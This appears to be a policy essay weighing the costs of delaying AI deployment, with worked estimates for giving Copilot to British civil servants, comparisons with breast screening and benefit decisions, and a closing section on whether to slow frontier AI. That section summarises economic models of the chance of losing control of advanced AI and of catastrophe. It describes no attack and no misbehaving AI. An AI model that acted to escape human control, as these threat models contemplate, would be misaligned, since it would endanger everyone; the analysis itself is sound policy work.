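The simplest reason for caution is doubt about the benefits. Parker warns that AI companies shape much of the research on AI and productivity, and that in some studies researchers ask an AI system which jobs AI could do, often without consulting anyone who does those jobs. An estimate of the cost of delay that relies on such research repeats its bias.

Some harm also cannot be undone. Australia refunded the victims of Robodebt, but a refund could not help people who had killed themselves after receiving a debt notice.

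The burdens may fall on people who gain little. The Tony Blair Institute notes that many AI systems learn from data collected in rich countries and may work less well elsewhere. Developers have therefore often tested AI least in the places where the institute expects it to help most.

Many of those affected never agreed to take part, and a benefit claimant may not know that AI contributed to the decision.

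Finally, a government can come to depend on a supplier. Microsoft has a five-year agreement with the British government that gives public bodies savings on its products, including Copilot. Once staff rely on the assistant, the government will find it hard to refuse a higher price when the agreement ends. The MP Chi Onwurah has also argued that bundling Copilot with Microsoft 365 raises competition concerns, according to ITPro's *Microsoft justifies 365 price increases after MP concerns*.

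Supporters of faster deployment can reasonably reply that the same objections apply to existing services. Nobody tested the current waiting list in a trial, and patients did not consent to being on it. Old computer systems also tie departments to suppliers, and a death while waiting for care is as irreversible as one caused by software. Opponents of an AI system should therefore show that it would make matters worse, not just that it has faults.

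Those who favor caution can answer that a failing service does not prove that a particular tool would improve it. An automated system can also repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. The people it harms are often different from the people it helps, so a quicker decision for one claimant does not compensate another whom the system has wrongly accused of fraud.

Supporters of speed are right that the comparison should include the harm from waiting, but the size of that harm needs evidence, as the cautious side argues. The balance varies so much between systems that it has to be calculated for each one.

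### A year's delay for half a million civil servants

Suppose the British government waits a year before giving an AI office assistant to 500,000 civil servants, roughly the whole civil service. Staff work 220 days a year and an hour of their time costs £30. The government trials suggest three possible savings per person: 26 minutes a day, 19 minutes and 12 minutes. The gross value of a year's use is:

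**500,000 staff × minutes saved per day ÷ 60 × 220 days × £30**

This comes to £1.43bn, £1.05bn or £0.66bn. Verdict, a technology news site, used the cross-government trial to make a rough estimate of £1.25bn to £1.5bn a year for the whole civil service, which is close to the highest of the three.

Licences are the main cost. Insight's *Microsoft Services GCloud 15 Pricing Information* (2026), a reseller's price list based on the government's agreement with Microsoft, shows a Copilot price of £23.30 per person a month, or £279.60 a year, before VAT. Rochford's *Microsoft 365 & Azure* (2026) gives another public-sector price of £24.26 a month. Licences for 500,000 people would cost £140m a year at the first price and £146m at the second.

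Training hardly affects the cost of delay. HMRC staff must complete a 90-minute session before they get a licence, according to Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI*. For half a million people, that time would be worth £22.5m, but a government that starts a year late still has to train them, so it saves less than £1m by postponing the expense.

The table shows the cost of a one-year delay at Insight's price, for different realisation rates. It assumes a fixed end date, because today's assistant will soon be obsolete. A negative figure means waiting saves money.

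| Time saved per day | 0% realised | 10% realised | 25% realised | 50% realised | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | −£140m | £3m | £218m | £575m | 9.8% |
| 19 minutes | −£140m | −£35m | £121m | £383m | 13.4% |
| 12 minutes | −£140m | −£74m | £25m | £190m | 21.2% |

Delay changes from a net saving to a net cost at a realisation rate between about 10% and 21%. The few existing measurements are in the same region, so they don't settle which it would be. American clinicians who used AI note-taking tools turned about 16% of the time they saved into extra visits. At that rate, a year's delay would cost £89m if the assistant saves 26 minutes a day, but would save £34m if it saves 12 minutes.

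Even the largest figure in the table, £575m, is little more than 1% of the £45bn that ministers have quoted, and most of it would not be cash. To fund the licences from savings, the civil service would have to cut about 2,900 posts, or 0.6% of its staff. If it cut none, the Treasury would pay £140m more a year, however much the time saved is worth.

Several assumptions make the delay look more costly than it would be. The 19-minute result comes from central office staff, as Markson (2026) notes in *Copilot trial*. Prison officers and jobcentre staff spend less of the day writing documents. If half of the 500,000 gained nothing, the benefit would halve while the licence bill stayed the same, and the break-even rates would double to between 20% and 42%. The table also leaves out failures and harm. A 5% yearly chance of a £500m security breach would reduce the assistant's value by £25m a year,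 enough to cancel the whole cost of delay at 12 minutes and 25%.

Better software, however, would lower the break-even rate. If a newer assistant saved 40 minutes a day at the same price, the rate would fall to 6.4%. iTnews' *Fed gov pays to access at least six AI suites* reports that AI has changed so much since Australia's government trial that the two periods "can't really be compared". Australian agencies have since taken up about 29,000 paid Copilot licences, which suggests their managers see some value in the tool.

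The government can get more value from licences by choosing who receives them. Suppose the 12-minute average comes from half the staff saving 24 minutes and the rest saving nothing. At a realisation rate of 25%, giving everyone a licence is worth £25m a year, while giving one only to the half who benefit is worth £95m a year. Thomas and Woolgar (2025) report in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* that the Department for Business and Trade's evaluation identified groups of users who may benefit more than others, so a department could make a reasonable guess at where to start.

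### A screening aid and an automated benefit decision

An office assistant is an easy case because a bad draft mostly wastes time. Two other systems are useful comparisons, since the case for delay is stronger for one and weaker for the other.

Sweden's MASAI trial provides strong evidence for an AI aid in breast screening. A radiologist still reads every scan, women choose whether to attend, and a hospital can go back to two human readers if it still employs enough of them. Most of the people who bear the risk also stand to benefit. If the service can test and treat the extra patients promptly, and the software is cheap enough, another year's delay out of general caution is hard to justify. A year's delay to hire pathologists could be worthwhile, but the reason would be capacity rather than safety.

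When an AI system decides benefit claims, the savings go mainly to taxpayers, while the mistakes hurt claimants, who may have no money to live on during an appeal. A department that has let its experienced caseworkers go also cannot quickly return to the old process. It should therefore gather evidence before deploying the system. A year spent checking the system's decisions against those of experienced staff could easily be worth more than the savings it postpones.

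Delay still hurts claimants because they are waiting for money. A department could let the AI system approve straightforward claims at once and send every other case to a caseworker, so that the system could never refuse anyone. Its mistakes would lead to some overpayments, which the department could limit by rechecking a sample. Most claimants would be paid sooner, and the department would avoid most of the risk that justifies caution.

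### Tests for an estimate

Anyone who uses an estimate of the cost of delay should apply the same standard of evidence to the benefits and harms of deployment. If a before-and-after study is good enough to show that an AI system saves lives, it is also good enough to show that one causes harm. Officials who insist on a randomised trial before they believe in a benefit should not accept an anecdote as proof of a danger. Forecasts of benefits and harms should both be given as ranges, because a consultancy's model of future savings and an expert's worry about future misuse are both informed guesses.

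When someone uses an estimate of the cost of delay to argue against safety work, the estimate should include only the delay that the safety work adds. Suppose contracts and data took up the first nine months of the civil service's year of delay, and security and privacy checks took up the last three. At a realisation rate of 25%, the checks would cost between £6m and £54m, compared with £25m to £218m for the whole year. To be worth that cost, they would have to lower the chance of a £500m breach by about 1 percentage point at the low end of the range, or 11 at the high end. It is more useful for officials to discuss whether a particular check is likely to do that than whether they are for or against speed.

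Giving a range is more honest than giving a single figure, and it also shows what to find out next. Parker recommends ranges for productivity research and wants researchers to check people's own estimates of time saved against what they produce. In the worked estimate, increasing the time saved from 12 to 26 minutes at a realisation rate of 25% raises the cost of delay by £193m. Increasing the realisation rate from 10% to 50% at 19 minutes raises it by £418m. A department should therefore spend more of its research budget on finding out what staff do with the time saved, and less on surveying how many minutes they think they save.

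A net total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Suppose a system gives 100,000 claimants a decision a week sooner, which is worth £20 to each of them, but wrongly refuses 500 people, who lose £4,000 each. The gains and losses are both £2m, so the net benefit is zero and a delay appears to cost nothing. Yet few people would regard deploying the system and delaying it as equivalent. Analysts should list the groups separately and leave ministers to defend the trade-off in public.

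If a department can withdraw a system cheaply, it can often try the system on a smaller scale instead of choosing between a full launch and a full delay. Rochford lists Copilot with a 12-month commitment, so trying it with 50,000 staff would risk about £15m in licences. If the department chose those staff at random, the other 450,000 would be the comparison group that the cross-government trial lacked. The department could then extend, change or stop using the tool depending on the result.

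A staged release works only if the limit at each stage holds. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adjustable speed cap. Under their assumptions, no other policy both gives the best guaranteed result and remains one that a regulator would want to enforce later. A regulator that announced a different safe policy might later prefer to abandon it halfway, and a firm that expected this would plan accordingly. The cap can also allow for time spent on repairs, since slower expansion gives people longer to fix faults while they are still small.

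### Why slowing frontier AI is a separate question

The benefits of AI in hospitals and offices are not necessarily an argument against slowing the development of frontier AI, the most capable models that the leading companies are building. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a very long slowdown from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power among more companies and countries.

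During a pause in development, existing models would stay in use and a hospital could go on installing today's tools. Most public services are a long way from using these tools fully. The loss to public services would be the improvement they missed. At 26 minutes and a realisation rate of 25%, the office assistant produces £358m of benefit a year. If a one-year pause meant doing without a version that was 15% better, the loss would be £54m, compared with £218m for delaying the assistant itself. The loss would be larger if the next models could do whole jobs that today's cannot.

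Public services are also a small part of what is at stake. Britain has about 69 million people, with perhaps 40 years of life left on average. At £20,000 per QALY, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of a disaster that would kill them all is worth about £55m, as much as the improved assistant. Faster progress could also bring benefits far larger than those in public services. About 170,000 people die each day worldwide, and if more advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a one-year pause would result in about 620,000 deaths that could have been prevented. An estimate for office software can't be used to judge which of these amounts is more realistic.

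Several economic models try to compare them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows an AI company from a system that can do all its own programming to one that beats top human experts at almost everything. The monthly danger of losing control of AI is:

**Danger = (danger of using the current model + danger per step forward × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)**

Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to build knowledge, which reduces every later danger. But it also lengthens exposure to each model along the way. Whether a slowdown helps therefore depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured this.

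At full speed, AI development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both numbers from the AI Futures Project's worked example and treats them as a scenario, not an estimate. One alternative is to spend a year entirely on safety research and then follow the original path, with all spare computing power also going to safety. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than the scenario assumes. Because the company has no computing power left to serve customers, they lose all the value of AI services in the first two years and 13% of the total value over five years.

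In the model, the final system without protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the limit Gan sets, so researchers must halve the danger 5.8 times. At best, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months, and a rival's progress allows at most 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the safety limit and the deadline. If it achieves nothing, stretching development from 18 months to 30 raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

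Much depends on the 75% figure. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, though for somewhat different questions. If every danger in the model were scaled down so that full speed carried a 5% risk, the same plan would reduce that risk to about 0.3%, and customers would give up just as much for a far smaller gain in safety.

The design of a slowdown affects public services as much as its length does. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where the computing power for extra safety research should come from. Taking it from customers means that hospitals and departments that rent AI lose some service immediately, but better models arrive on time. Taking it from capability research keeps current services running but delays the better models. In the paper's main scenario, the computing power should come from customers if the company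 can turn its research computers over to them as soon as development ends. Giving up 11.5% of services during the development period lowers a starting risk of 75% to 51%, or one of 25% to 14%.

When a hospital postpones an AI tool, the hospital and its patients bear most of the consequences. By contrast, an AI company shares the danger with everyone and loses ground to its rivals if it slows down alone. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three competing companies finish in 18 months but would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interests. If only one of them holds back, the others slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule. The 69-month figure leaves out the benefits to consumers, so it is not the best pace for society.

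Withholding a finished model also raises the question of whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that keeps back a model useful for both attack and defence. In the baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and ordinary defenders after 1.43. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so withholding the model gives the attackers an advantage. Withholding can still be the right choice, because a public release also helps less capable criminals and nobody can take the model back.

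The best-known argument that delay itself is deadly is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years. Bostrom calculates that they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence ended ageing, so launching it would raise average life expectancy even at a 97% risk of killing everyone. If it added only 20 years, the highest risk worth taking by this measure would be 33%. These thresholds compare launching now with never launching, so they do not show that launching now is better than launching later. When waiting makes the launch safer, the best choice in Bostrom's model is often a delay, usually of less than ten years. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before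 full use.

In the model, people face a constant 2.5% risk of death each year, which gives them 40 more years on average. If a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers that chance below about 18%. But only about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day, because many people are young. At that death rate, lowering the chance from 20% to 19.4% would be enough to justify the wait, so the case for a short pause is stronger than it is under the constant 2.5% rate.

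Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction, as Bostrom found in earlier work. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's new paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The rest is about whose lives count, and measuring the time saved in an office or the cancers found in a clinic doesn't help answer that question.
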